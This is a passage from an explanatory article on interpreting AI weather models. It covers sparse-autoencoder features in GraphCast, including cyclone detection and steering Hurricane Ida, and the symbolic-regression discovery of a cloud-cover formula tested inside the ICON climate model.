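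Teaching by example would also be harder than in chess. A grandmaster can take in a chessboard at a glance, but one GraphCast state has 235 million numbers, and a weather map shows only one or two of its variables. GraphCast also doesn't generate and compare alternative forecasts, so there are no rejected ones to set beside its output. Researchers would have to construct their own comparisons, perhaps between storms that strengthened and similar storms that didn't.

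Weather should be easier in one respect, because GraphCast's inputs and outputs are named physical quantities and scientists already know many of the patterns they form. Some features inside weather networks match known phenomena (see "What has been found inside AI weather models?").

### Optimism as a working assumption

Researchers can make use of weak optimism without first proving it. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, from May 2026, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues build it into a formal method for rewriting a network in simpler parts. They divide the length of an explanation into two costs:

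$$L = L^{\text{rep}} + L^{\text{int}}$$

The length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect, plus the number needed to explain those parts to a person. Rewriting the description to make it shorter helps only if it doesn't add more bits to the explanation of the parts than it saves. If a rewrite saves 1,000 bits of description but the new parts take 1,200 more bits to explain, the explanation is worse because it is 200 bits longer overall.

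A computer can calculate the length of a description in bits, but how hard the description is to understand depends on the reader. An optimistic way round this is to assign each possible description a probability $P$ and a length of $-\log_2 P$ bits, so a description with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Researchers give higher probabilities to the forms they expect people to find easier, such as those with few connections or a clear hierarchy. If this ranking matches what people find easier, every rewrite that shortens the description also improves the explanation as a whole.

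That is a big "if", and the proof doesn't show that it holds. Gauderis and colleagues say that none of their formal results assume optimism is true. They add that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, the search for a shorter description will fail, and the failure will show that there is none. This would be valuable because it would make optimism testable. But a search can also fail because the search method was poor. A failed attempt to compress GraphCast would count against optimism only to the extent that the same method had succeeded on networks of similar size whose workings people already understood.

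## What has been found inside AI weather models?

Most of the evidence about how AI weather models work comes from GraphCast, which is fairly small and free to download. Researchers typically run a single six-hour step, record the activations at the mesh nodes and look for patterns a meteorologist would recognise. Some then alter a pattern and check whether the forecast changes as expected.

### Rewriting the activations

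GraphCast has 512 activations at every mesh node after each of its 16 processing layers. Researchers call each of these 512 positions a neuron, and the simplest way to study one is to draw its values on a world map. Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) described software for this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* and tried it on a small version of GraphCast. The maps were hard to interpret. Neuron 360, for example, contributed to one pattern that followed large waves in the mid-latitude air flow and to another that followed humidity. Tempest and colleagues could not explain why it was also strongly active over most of Africa.

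A possible reason is that GraphCast represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron plays a part in several. A network can do this without much confusion if only a few of the concepts apply at any one place and time. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It rewrites the list of 512 activations at a node, $h$, as a sum of a few features:

$$z = \text{Top}_{32}\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_{j=1}^{4096} z_j d_j$$

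The learned weights $W$ give each of 4,096 features a value, and $\text{Top}_{32}$ keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has a direction $d_j$, which is a list of 512 numbers, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts $W$, the directions and $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. The training data contain no labels such as "hurricane" or "desert", so people have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, if anything.

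MacMillan and Ouellette trained autoencoders on about 2.4 billion lists of activations from layer 8, halfway through GraphCast, using 40 years of weather. They tried dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features and allowed between 16 and 256 to be active at once. Allowing more active features reduced the error but lengthened the description of each node, so the best settings formed a Pareto front. Their main results come from the version with 4,096 features and 32 active.

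### Sea ice and an untrained network

Many of the features follow a daily or yearly cycle. One is active over deserts and moves north and south with the seasons. Another follows the belt of heavy rain near the equator, and a third is active over rainforests in daylight.

Two features in GraphCast follow the extent of sea ice through the year, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic, although sea ice is neither an input nor an output of the model. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from the weather, but note that they have shown only a correlation. GraphCast receives the time of year, the position of each node and the temperature of the air near the surface, so a feature that represented very cold air over a polar ocean would also follow the ice closely. Testing the features in years with unusually little ice for the season would help to distinguish between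 these explanations, as would deleting them to see whether polar forecasts get worse.

MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random parameters. Its features had daily and seasonal rhythms as well, because sunlight puts these rhythms into the input data and a random calculation doesn't remove them. A seasonal rhythm is therefore not evidence that GraphCast has learned anything. Judged by eye, the 20 most active features in the trained network resembled weather patterns, while those in the random one mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. A cyclone score for the random network would have been more convincing than this visual comparison.

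### Finding cyclones

To look for tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette used weather maps from 2019 to 2021 on which people had marked the storms. For each feature, they fitted a curve that converts its value at a node into the probability that the node lies inside a cyclone. They then scored the result with a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap M|}{|A| + |M|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of nodes where the feature signals a cyclone, $M$ is the set of nodes inside a marked cyclone, and $A \cap M$ is their overlap. A perfect match scores 1. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. Only about one node in 10,000 is inside a cyclone, or roughly four nodes worldwide at a typical moment. A feature that signalled a cyclone at four nodes, two of them correctly, would score 0.5, so 0.48 is a good result.

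Comparing the autoencoder with single neurons may make it look better than it is. A weighted sum of all 512 neurons might detect cyclones just as well, and testing one neuron at a time cannot show whether it would. In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) used weighted sums of this kind to study Aurora, a Microsoft weather model with 1.3 billion parameters. The sums could detect the boundary between land and sea, extreme temperatures and unstable air, but were less successful with the rarest events. This method requires a researcher to choose the concept and supply labelled examples first, whereas the autoencoder found its cyclone feature without labelled examples.

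The autoencoder's advantage was much smaller for atmospheric rivers. These narrow bands of moist air carry most of the water vapour moving towards the poles across the mid-latitudes, as Lam and colleagues explain. A single neuron scored 0.30, better than one of the autoencoders and close to the others, perhaps because these bands closely follow the amount of moisture in the air. A later study by Mathai and colleagues (2026) found features in GraphCast that track the intensity of an atmospheric river and persist through the model's layers, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*.

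None of MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoders had a good feature for blocking, in which an area of high pressure stays in place for days and diverts the weather around it; the best score was 0.1. GraphCast may not represent blocking at all, since its input is only two states six hours apart and blocking is defined partly by how long a pattern lasts. Or it may represent blocking with many features together, which a test of single features would miss.

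### Strengthening Hurricane Ida

A feature can match cyclones perfectly without affecting the forecast, so MacMillan and Ouellette changed feature 3243 while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida.

1. They started the forecast from the weather at 12:00 UTC on 28 August 2021, when Ida was beginning to strengthen rapidly.
2. At layer 8 they used the autoencoder to find the value $z$ of the cyclone feature at every node.
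3. They multiplied $z$ by $1+\gamma$, for values of $\gamma$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and left all the other features alone.
4. They ran the remaining layers and made the same change at every step of a ten-day forecast.

The autoencoder never reproduces the activations exactly, so they added its error back in unchanged. The whole operation then reduces to

$$h' = h + \gamma z d$$

where $d$ is the direction of the cyclone feature. With $\gamma = 0$, GraphCast produces its normal forecast.

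Increasing $\gamma$ strengthened the forecast winds and lowered the pressure at the centre of the storm. At most settings, Ida kept roughly the same path and weakened after reaching land, as real hurricanes do. The largest setting, $\gamma = 0.5$, produced a physically impossible storm that intensified out of control.

MacMillan and Ouellette then checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Conservation of mass requires that where air flows together, it must also move up or down. Hydrostatic balance requires the fall in pressure with height to match the weight of the air. Both held about as well as could be expected at all but the extreme settings. The third check, gradient wind balance, is specific to rotating storms:

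$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + fv$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v$ is the speed of the wind around it, and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 27 degrees north and 100 kilometres from the eye, a wind of 40 metres per second requires $Z$ to rise by about 1.9 metres per kilometre, and a wind of 50 metres per second requires about 2.9. If changing the feature had raised only the wind speed, the two sides of the equation would no longer have matched. At moderate settings they did match, so wind and pressure had changed together.

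This is good evidence that the feature affects how strong GraphCast's hurricanes are. It is weaker evidence that the feature represents a hurricane in a physically correct way, because the later layers may have restored the balance. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) makes it more likely, because it found that the smaller-scale winds in GraphCast's forecasts become better balanced from layer to layer. The experiment also couldn't show whether the feature can create a hurricane, since it multiplied the feature's value, and multiplying zero gives zero. Testing that would require copying the feature's activity from a storm into a calm sea, which is the last of Harding's three tests for whether a network uses a concept.

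### Correcting storms that are too weak

GraphCast tends to underestimate how far the pressure falls at the centre of rapidly intensifying cyclones. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, tried to correct this using features that seem to cause strengthening. From MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder, they chose one feature that is active where air rises strongly (convection) and another active where air near the surface rotates (vorticity). They tested both on seven storms, including Ida.

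When Gu and Last lowered either feature to its usual level on storm-free days, the forecast storms deepened by a median of 2.5 hectopascals less for convection and 3.0 less for vorticity. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals. Doing the same to unrelated features changed the result by less than 0.1 hectopascals. But inside the storms, the unrelated features were only about 2 per cent as active as the convection features, so lowering them removed very little. Gu and Last ran a fairer control, using random changes of equal size, only for a group of three convection features.

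Raising the features made the storms deeper. With the best setting for each storm, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51 per cent for convection and 42 per cent for vorticity. A forecaster could not know the best setting in advance, so Gu and Last also chose the setting for each storm from the results of the other six.

| Forecast | Median error in central pressure |
|---|---|
| GraphCast, unmodified | 6.4 hectopascals |
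| Convection feature raised | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature raised | 2.5 |
| Average error of the other six storms added to the forecast | 2.3 |

The last row shows a standard statistical correction that requires no knowledge of GraphCast's internal workings, and it did slightly better than the best feature. The errors are measured against ERA5, in which the central pressures of these storms are more than 40 hectopascals too high, so even a forecast with a perfect score would be wrong.

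The vorticity result is still useful for understanding GraphCast, because the same change to one named part reduced a known error in all seven storms. That comes close to the standard climate modellers met when they traced CESM2's excessive cooling to a cap on ice particles. But although Gu and Last have a setting that compensates for the error, they don't know why GraphCast makes it.

### Features tied to the mesh

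MacMillan and Ouellette found some features in GraphCast whose activity follows the layout of the model's mesh rather than the weather. The mesh starts as a 20-sided solid whose faces divide into smaller and smaller triangles, and nodes from the early stages have long-range connections that later nodes lack. They called these features "grid-locked" and left open whether the features help the forecast.

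Gu and Last identified grid-locked features by shifting the input variables east by angles from 45 to 270 degrees and checking which features stayed in place on the mesh instead of moving with the weather. Six features met their criterion. Deleting one of them raised the error by 19 per cent in two-day forecasts of the height at which the pressure is 500 hectopascals. Deleting a feature that was fixed to the continents and had similar coverage made almost no difference. Many of the other grid-locked features also mattered little.

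Setting a constantly active feature to zero puts GraphCast in a state that never occurred during training, which could do damage whatever the feature's role. Replacing the feature with its average value would be a test that disturbs the model less. Removing the feature fixed to the continents did no harm, even though it too has a fixed pattern, which partly addresses this concern.

Gu and Last suggest that grid-locked features may help to carry local information around the globe, but in a preliminary test, deleting one of them hardly changed the effects of raising the vorticity feature. Whatever their role, at least one of these features belongs in a theory of GraphCast, as does the blur in its forecasts. Anyone can understand the layout of the mesh, so these features are not alien concepts. But a researcher who kept only the features with meteorological names would leave out a part that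 GraphCast depends on.

### How many features describe a cyclone?

GraphCast could represent a cyclone's several properties with one feature or with hundreds. Liu and colleagues examined 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019 at 2,115 time steps, six hours apart. They trained five autoencoders on layer 8 that differed only in their random seeds, and later did the same for each of the remaining layers, for a total of 80 autoencoders.

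They gave each feature a score $x_i$ for how well it matches a property, then turned the scores into shares and calculated an effective number of features:

$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is 4 if four features have equal shares, but about 1.9 if one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, because the large share counts for more. The results for one of the layer 8 dictionaries were as follows.

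| Property of the cyclone | What earns a feature a high score | Effective number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Position | It is active at the cyclone's nodes and nowhere else | 18.5 |
| Pressure structure | It is stronger where the pressure around the storm is lower | 59.5 |
| Intensity | Its highest value in the storm, on a scale from 0 to 1, is close to the storm's intensity on a similar scale | 703.1 |

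It is tempting to conclude that GraphCast stores a storm's position in a few places and spreads its intensity over hundreds, but the scores are not equally strict. A feature loses position points for being active anywhere else on Earth. The intensity score ignores everything outside the storm:

$$x_i = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{L_i}{L_0}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the typical gap between the feature's scaled value and the storm's scaled intensity. $L_0$, about 0.252, is the gap for a feature that is always zero, which is also the typical scaled intensity.

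A feature can do well on this score without responding to intensity. For example, a feature's highest value could be 0.25 in every storm, weak or strong. If the intensity is within 0.1 of that value at half of the time steps, the feature's median gap is at most 0.1 and it scores at least 0.60. The GraphCast feature that best matched the cyclones' positions had a median gap of at least 0.18, so it scores at most 0.29.

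The figure of 703 is therefore at least partly the product of a lenient measure. Intensity may still be spread over many features, but this number isn't evidence of that. Liu and colleagues could test the measure by shuffling the intensities among the storms and repeating the calculation. If the result stayed near 700, the number would reflect the measure and not GraphCast. The correlation between each feature's value and the intensity across storms would be a stricter score.

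A more secure finding is that GraphCast's deeper layers seem to represent cyclones where they will be in six hours, which is how far ahead the model forecasts. In each layer, Liu and colleagues took the feature that best matched the cyclones' current positions and checked how well it matched their positions six hours later. Up to layer 7, these features typically matched the current positions at least as well as the later ones. From layer 8 onwards they matched the later positions better, and from layer 9 the same was true of the pressure structure. This result held across the five autoencoders at each layer.

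### Other runs and other dictionaries

The features differed from one autoencoder to the next. Across the five trained on layer 8, the median F1 of the best position feature ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. In one of the five, the feature that best matched the position was not the one that best matched the pressure structure. Feature numbers also do not correspond between runs. Feature 1710 tracks Arctic ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary, but it is one of the four best cyclone features in one of Liu's.

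Other research has found the same problem outside weather models. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features, especially when they kept only a fixed number of the largest values, as the GraphCast autoencoders do. Liu and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that features that differ between runs can still, as a group, cover the same set of directions.

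A claim that "GraphCast has a cyclone feature" is therefore partly a claim about one autoencoder. In every run, Liu and colleagues found several features that match each property of a cyclone, and some of the features that match its position also match its pressure structure. Changing feature 3243 does change the forecast of Ida, but another training run might produce a different feature that works just as well.

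The results also depend on the autoencoder's design. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) studied SONNY, a weather model with 20.5 million parameters. An ordinary autoencoder applies one fixed rule to decide when a feature is active. Cheon let each feature learn its own response curve, an idea from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), so that a feature could stay near zero in normal weather and rise sharply in extreme conditions. This autoencoder used 975 of its 1,024 possible features, compared with 566 under the ordinary rule, but its reconstruction accounted for slightly less of the variation in the activations (84.2 per cent, compared with 86.6).

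One of the new features was active over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave. The closest match in the ordinary autoencoder was centred 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. For Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, both autoencoders had a feature within 3 degrees of the storm. Cheon concludes that learned curves are essential for understanding weather models, but two case studies can't establish that. The ordinary autoencoder was also a weak baseline, since nearly half of its features were unused. MacMillan and Ouellette had added a training penalty to reduce that problem.

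Cheon also added the heatwave feature's direction to SONNY's activations. At the strongest setting, the forecast warmed by an average of 1.42°C over Europe, and by more than 3°C in parts of it, but hardly changed elsewhere. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added, which Cheon takes as a sign that the feature represents heatwave intensity on a continuous scale. But the direction was added in the network's last full-width block, after which little computation remains, so almost any direction might produce a nearly proportional response.

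### Forecasts from unfinished calculations

Beylich and colleagues avoided the problem of naming features by turning the activations back into weather maps. They took the activations after each layer and passed them straight to the decoder, which normally receives only the final ones. Different layers arrange their information differently, so they first trained a "translator" for each layer:

$$\hat X_i = \text{decoder}(W_i h_i + b_i)$$

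Here $h_i$ is the list of activations after layer $i$, the matrix $W_i$ and offset $b_i$ are the translator, and $\hat X_i$ is the resulting forecast. The same translator applies at every point on the globe. The results were similar for GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, even though the three models have quite different architectures.

Forecasts improved with almost every layer. The early layers made smooth changes over large areas, and the later ones added finer detail. For the 500-hectopascal height in GraphCast, the typical wavelength of the changes shrank from about 3,000 kilometres to under 600. Humidity forecasts improved mostly in the later layers. Winds and pressures were in balance at large scales from the start and came into balance gradually at smaller scales.

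Even with all of GraphCast's processing layers skipped, its encoder, translator and decoder alone reduced the error for most variables to between 30 and 70 per cent of the error of persistence, the forecast that nothing will change. The nodes had not yet exchanged any information, but each had two successive states of the weather around it, its own position and the time. That is apparently enough to extrapolate the movement of a wave or the daily warming of the ground.

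Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder make a substantial part of the forecast. But some of that part may come from the translator, which does a little forecasting because they trained it to predict the final activations from the early ones. The result shows that the early activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can use, but not that GraphCast itself has made a forecast at that point.

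The similarity between models raises the hope of a theory that covers all of them. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) propose one. They treat the activations at each mesh node as the position of a particle in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and suggest that each layer moves the particles downhill on a learned surface $F$, which they call a free energy:

$$\frac{dh}{ds} = -\nabla F(h)$$

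where $s$ is depth in the network. The equation is short, but nobody has written down $F$, and a full description of it might be as long as the network. Craig and colleagues point out that working from large scales to small is consistent with their hypothesis. It is also what one would expect without it. As Beylich and colleagues note, most of the variation in the atmosphere is at large scales, so any network that reduces its error quickly will correct those first.

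### From features to a whole forecast

Features provide a vocabulary for describing GraphCast, but so far not a compact theory of it. The 4,096 feature directions for one layer contain about 2.1 million numbers. Dictionaries for all 16 layers would contain 33.6 million, almost as many as GraphCast has parameters. With 32 active features at each node in each layer, a single six-hour step involves about 21 million active features across the 16 layers. MacMillan and Ouellette describe about a dozen of the 4,096 features in their dictionary. A shorter account is possible only if a few features are enough to answer a particular question. For example, one feature may be enough to explain the strength of a hurricane in the model's forecast.

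The features also leave out some of the information in a model's activations. When MacMillan and Ouellette changed Ida, they added the autoencoder's error back so that GraphCast would work normally. This was sensible for the experiment, but it meant that later layers could use information that no feature describes. In SONNY, the features leave about 16 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. That part may still matter, because an autoencoder can miss rare events and still have a low average error.

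Another gap is the links between nodes. GraphCast computes activations for each of the 327,660 links in its mesh, eight times as many as there are nodes, and passes them from layer to layer. MacMillan and Ouellette left these activations out, partly because they would need about ten times as much storage. Beylich and colleagues could ignore them because the decoder doesn't use them. But the processing layers use them to help determine what each node receives from its neighbours, so an account of how a distant pressure system affects a storm will probably need to include them.

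Nobody has yet traced a whole forecast from input to output. Cheon describes a "circuit" in SONNY in which one early feature promotes the heatwave feature and another suppresses it. The evidence is that the activity of these two features had correlations of 0.90 and −0.90 with the heatwave feature's activity over 500 days in 2016 and 2017. Any two features that follow the seasons could be strongly correlated over such a period, even if neither affects the other. A proper test would be to change the early features and see whether the heatwave feature changes too.

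Gu and Last did something closer to this in GraphCast by doubling three vorticity features throughout a forecast of Ida. After 48 hours, the total activity of the cyclone feature was about 65 per cent higher than in the normal forecast. This experiment tested one link between named features, but the link spans eight complete forecast steps, and nobody has worked out what happens in between. A full explanation of the Ida forecast would have to show how the first eight layers build the cyclone feature from wind, pressure and humidity, which later features it changes, and how those features lower the forecast pressure.

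## Can a trained network be replaced by an equation?

Nobody has a compact theory of a whole GraphCast forecast, but a single parameterisation is much easier to capture in an equation. One parameterisation estimates cloud cover, the share of a grid cell that clouds fill. A climate model needs this number to calculate how much sunlight the clouds reflect and how much rain they produce. Researchers have trained networks to estimate cloud cover, and have also found a formula with about ten adjustable numbers that comes fairly close to the networks' accuracy.

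### The Pareto front

On a chart of error against number of parameters for every model tried, a model is on the Pareto front if no other model beats it on one measure without being worse on the other. Beucler, Grundner and colleagues (2024) drew such fronts for several atmospheric processes in *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value*. A front is a rough, measured counterpart of the rate-distortion curve described in "Must a large network have a short description?".

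The climate model ICON normally uses the 1989 Sundqvist scheme, in which clouds appear when relative humidity (how close the air is to saturation) passes a threshold and spread as the humidity rises further. The scheme has eight parameters, four for land and four for sea. Even after Beucler and colleagues retuned it, its typical error is as large as 25 percentage points of cloud cover. They found that a linear formula in humidity and temperature is more accurate with only three parameters, so the Sundqvist scheme is not on the Pareto front.

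| Model | Parameters | Typical error in cloud cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sundqvist scheme | 8 | up to about 25 percentage points |
| Chosen formula | 11 | 10.2 |
| An earlier neural network | 9,345 | 8.5 |
| Best neural network, with 24 input variables | about 10,000 | 5.5 |

The formula and the best network come from *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (Grundner, Beucler and colleagues, 2023), which reports mean squared errors of 104 for the formula and 30.5 for the network. The table gives the square roots of these values. Going from eight parameters to eleven more than halves the error, but halving it again takes about a thousand times as many parameters.

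A front includes only the models that somebody tried, so a better formula may exist. The number of parameters is also a crude measure of simplicity. As Grundner and colleagues point out, $ax$ and $\sin(e^{ax})$ have one parameter each, but the first is much easier to understand.

### Symbolic regression

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of a formula and a computer fits the numbers in it. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. Most programs do this by imitating evolution:

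1. The program builds a population of random formulas from the input variables, constants and operations such as addition and division.
2. It scores each formula for accuracy and simplicity.
3. It keeps the best ones, and makes new formulas by altering parts of them at random or swapping parts between two of them.
4. It repeats this for many generations.

Someone has to decide what counts as a simple equation. Grundner and colleagues gave division twice the complexity score of addition, exponentials and sines three times the score, and more exotic functions nine times.

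The number of possible formulas grows extremely fast with their length. *SR-Scientist* (2025) notes that finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to do it in a reasonable time. In that paper, a language model runs the search, analysing the data and testing formulas as it goes. Grundner and colleagues used an evolutionary program called PySR. Its formulas never used more than six input variables, however many it was given, so they first had to find out which variables mattered.

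### From a storm simulation to a formula

Grundner and colleagues started with two 40-day ICON simulations, one from August 2016 and one from January 2020, with grid cells about 2.5 kilometres wide. They then worked in five stages.

1. **Averaging.** They averaged the results over cells about 80 kilometres wide, a typical size for a climate model. Each of these covers about a thousand of the original cells. An original cell counted as completely cloudy if it held more than one milligram of liquid water or ice per kilogram of air, and as clear otherwise.
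2. **Ranking the variables.** They had 24 candidates, including temperature, pressure, wind, and how fast each changes with height. They trained a network on each variable alone, kept the best variable, and then tested which second variable helped most, and so on. Finding the best three this way takes 69 networks, while testing every combination of three would take 2,024. The shortcut can miss a good combination. The top five were relative humidity, ice, liquid water, temperature, and the change in relative humidity with height.
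3. **Searching.** PySR and a second program searched for formulas in these five variables and produced about 600.
4. **Screening.** Grundner and colleagues looked for readable formulas that accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in cloud cover and met most of seven physical constraints. For example, cloud cover must be zero where there is no liquid water or ice, and it must not fall when humidity rises.
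5. **Refitting.** They adjusted the constants in the surviving formulas once more.

They also checked the constraints against the simulation. The rule for humidity always held. The rules that cloud cover should not fall as liquid or ice increases, or rise as temperature increases, held in only about three quarters of the comparisons. The chosen formula therefore reflects both the simulated clouds and scientists' expectations of how clouds behave.

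The method is still in use. *Maximum updraft velocity beyond CAPE* (2026) uses networks to pick the variables that predict how fast air rises in storms, then searches for a formula in those variables.

### Three terms

The chosen formula gives cloud cover as a fraction, $C = I_1 + I_2 + I_3$, where

$$I_1 = 0.4435 + 1.16\,u - 0.0145\,\tau + 2.03\,u^2 + 0.00066\,\tau^2 u$$

$$I_2 = 0.2\,(g+3)\,g^2$$

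$$I_3 = \frac{-1}{q_l/1.16 + q_i/0.31 + 1.06}$$

Here $u$ is relative humidity minus its average of 0.60, and $\tau$ is the temperature minus its average of 257 K (−16°C), in degrees. The variable $g$ is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height, and $q_l$ and $q_i$ are the amounts of liquid water and ice, in milligrams per kilogram of air. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. A separate rule sets cloud cover to zero if the cell has no liquid water or ice.

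The first term covers humidity and temperature. Humid air has more cloud, and each further increase in humidity adds more than the last. Warm air generally has less cloud. The final product matters when the temperature is far from average, adding cloud to humid air and removing it from dry air. $I_1$ is a Taylor expansion, a standard way to approximate almost any smooth function near a chosen point, so we can learn little about the physics from its form.

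The second term responds to inversions, layers in which the air gets warmer with height. An inversion traps moist air under dry air, and wide sheets of low cloud called stratocumulus form beneath it, as happens off California and Peru. Relative humidity falls steeply at the top of the cloud. When humidity falls with height, the term adds at most 0.8 to the cloud, and it does so when $g$ is −2, which is a drop of 20 percentage points in 100 metres.

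The third term depends on condensates, which are liquid water and ice. It is always negative, and it removes nearly all the cloud when there is hardly any condensate and very little when there is plenty.

For example, a cell might have average humidity and temperature, no change in humidity with height, and 10 milligrams of liquid per kilogram of air. The three terms are then 0.44, 0 and −0.10, so clouds cover 34 per cent of the cell. If the relative humidity rises to 80 per cent, cloud cover rises to about 65 per cent.

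The formula has ten fitted constants, so Beucler and colleagues call it a ten-parameter equation. Grundner and colleagues count eleven parameters because they include the rule for cells without condensate. Neither count includes the average humidity and temperature, which are taken directly from the data.

*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) warns that people may struggle with formulas of more than about 10 or 20 nodes, counting every variable, constant and operation as a node. The cloud formula has about 50 nodes but is still readable because, like the formula for ocean heat in "How much of an explanation can one person hold in mind?", it splits into three terms that a reader can consider separately. Each term has no more than two variables.

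Being able to read the formula helped Grundner and colleagues correct it. They calculated its slope and found that it predicted more cloud cover as very dry air became drier, which at average temperature happened below about 32 per cent humidity. They put a lower limit on the humidity that enters the formula, which affected about 1 per cent of cases and did not reduce its accuracy. Their best network has a similar error above 95 per cent humidity, where its predicted cloud cover falls as the air gets moister, but it would be hard to correct in the same way.

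### Why ice counts for more than liquid

The formula is nearly four times as sensitive to ice as to liquid. In the example, one milligram of liquid gives no cloud cover, but replacing the liquid with one milligram of ice gives 21 per cent. This is odd, because an original cell in the simulation data counted as cloudy above the same threshold whether it held liquid or ice.

Grundner and colleagues explain this by how liquid and ice are distributed within a large cell. High concentrations of ice are rare, so a given average amount of ice usually covers more of the area than the same amount of liquid. For example, a large cell might contain 1,000 small cells that average 10 milligrams each. Clouds cover 10 per cent of the area if 100 of the small cells hold 100 milligrams of liquid each, but 40 per cent if 400 of them hold 25 milligrams of ice each. A likely physical cause is that ice clouds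 form high up, where the air rising in storms spreads sideways.

They then checked this mathematically by approximating the distributions of liquid and ice amounts in the small cells with exponential curves, calculating the expected cloud cover, and comparing it with the third term for small amounts of condensate. The faster large amounts become rare, the more sensitive cloud cover should be to condensate, and large amounts become rare faster for ice than for liquid. The exponential curves fit only loosely, so the argument explains the direction of the difference better than its size.

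If the difference does come from averaging over large cells, it should shrink as the cells get smaller and disappear at the original resolution. Beucler and colleagues similarly suggest that the relationship depends on scale. They think a network could have provided hints that ice matters more, but that explaining why would have been hard without the formula.

### Other formulas that fit

Many different equations often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect" (*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025). This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer physics from a formula, because another equation with almost the same error might suggest different physics.

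Grundner and colleagues published the runners-up, so the formulas can be compared. In all six of their PySR formulas, the term like $I_3$ is between 3.3 and 3.8 times as sensitive to ice as to liquid. *Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation* (2026) uses the same kind of evidence, on the grounds that a structure found by several independent searches is less likely to be an accident of the search. But if all the searches use the same flawed data, their agreement can't reveal the flaw.

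The inversion term is less well supported. One of the rival formulas replaces $I_2$ with a multiple of $g^2$. It has one parameter fewer and an error of 10.3 points instead of 10.2. The new term's contribution grows as the fall in humidity gets steeper, with no peak at −2. Grundner and colleagues chose the longer formula partly because it adapted better to ERA5. When both were refitted to a single column of ERA5 data, its error was 12.1 points and the rival's was 14.7. Yet when they refitted the longer formula to much more ERA5 data, they could delete the inversion term without losing accuracy.

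Longer formulas were not always more accurate. Grundner and colleagues also searched for a separate formula for each of four types of cloud. Together, the four formulas had 33 parameters, but their overall error was slightly larger than that of the single formula.

### Inside a climate model

Like a network, a formula that works on stored data may fail in a running climate model. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, put the formula into ICON's atmosphere model. At first the model produced far too much cloud, so they had to retune it.

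Grundner and colleagues adjusted 24 parameters, ten in the formula and the rest in other schemes, such as convection. They used the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which repeatedly discards the settings whose runs match observations worst and tries new ones near the better settings. Errors in clouds show up quickly, so the team started with two-day runs and moved on to runs of a week, a month and a year. The tuning took 830 runs, of which 741 lasted two days. They tuned the original model, which uses the Sundqvist scheme, in the same way.

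They then simulated 1979 to 1999 with observed sea surface temperatures. The typical error in cloud cover was 15 per cent lower worldwide than in the original model after automatic tuning, at 9.9 rather than 11.7 percentage points. It was 75 per cent lower over the Southern Ocean and 44 per cent lower in the subtropical stratocumulus regions. The model also gave plausible results in a 20-year run with the sea surface 4°C warmer, although there are no observations of such a climate to check them against.

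To separate the effect of the formula from that of the tuning, Grundner and colleagues swapped the two cloud schemes between the tuned models and retuned only the scheme they had put in.

| Rest of the model tuned for | Cloud scheme | Error in cloud cover (percentage points) | Error in reflected sunlight (watts per square metre) | Error in outgoing infrared (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
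| Sundqvist | Sundqvist | 11.66 | 11.41 | 8.62 |
| Sundqvist | Formula | 9.71 | 12.22 | 8.03 |
| Formula | Sundqvist | 11.59 | 14.64 | 8.16 |
| Formula | Formula | 9.87 | 11.30 | 8.34 |

The formula improved cloud cover by about the same amount in both models, so this gain does not depend on the tuning of the rest of the model. The results for radiation are less clear. Grundner and colleagues conclude that the formula also improves both kinds of radiation on average, but each scheme did better on reflected sunlight in the model tuned for it. The average improvement comes from the Sundqvist scheme's poor result in the model tuned for the formula. One would expect this if other parts of the model were compensating for errors in the clouds, as Lenhard and Winsberg warned.

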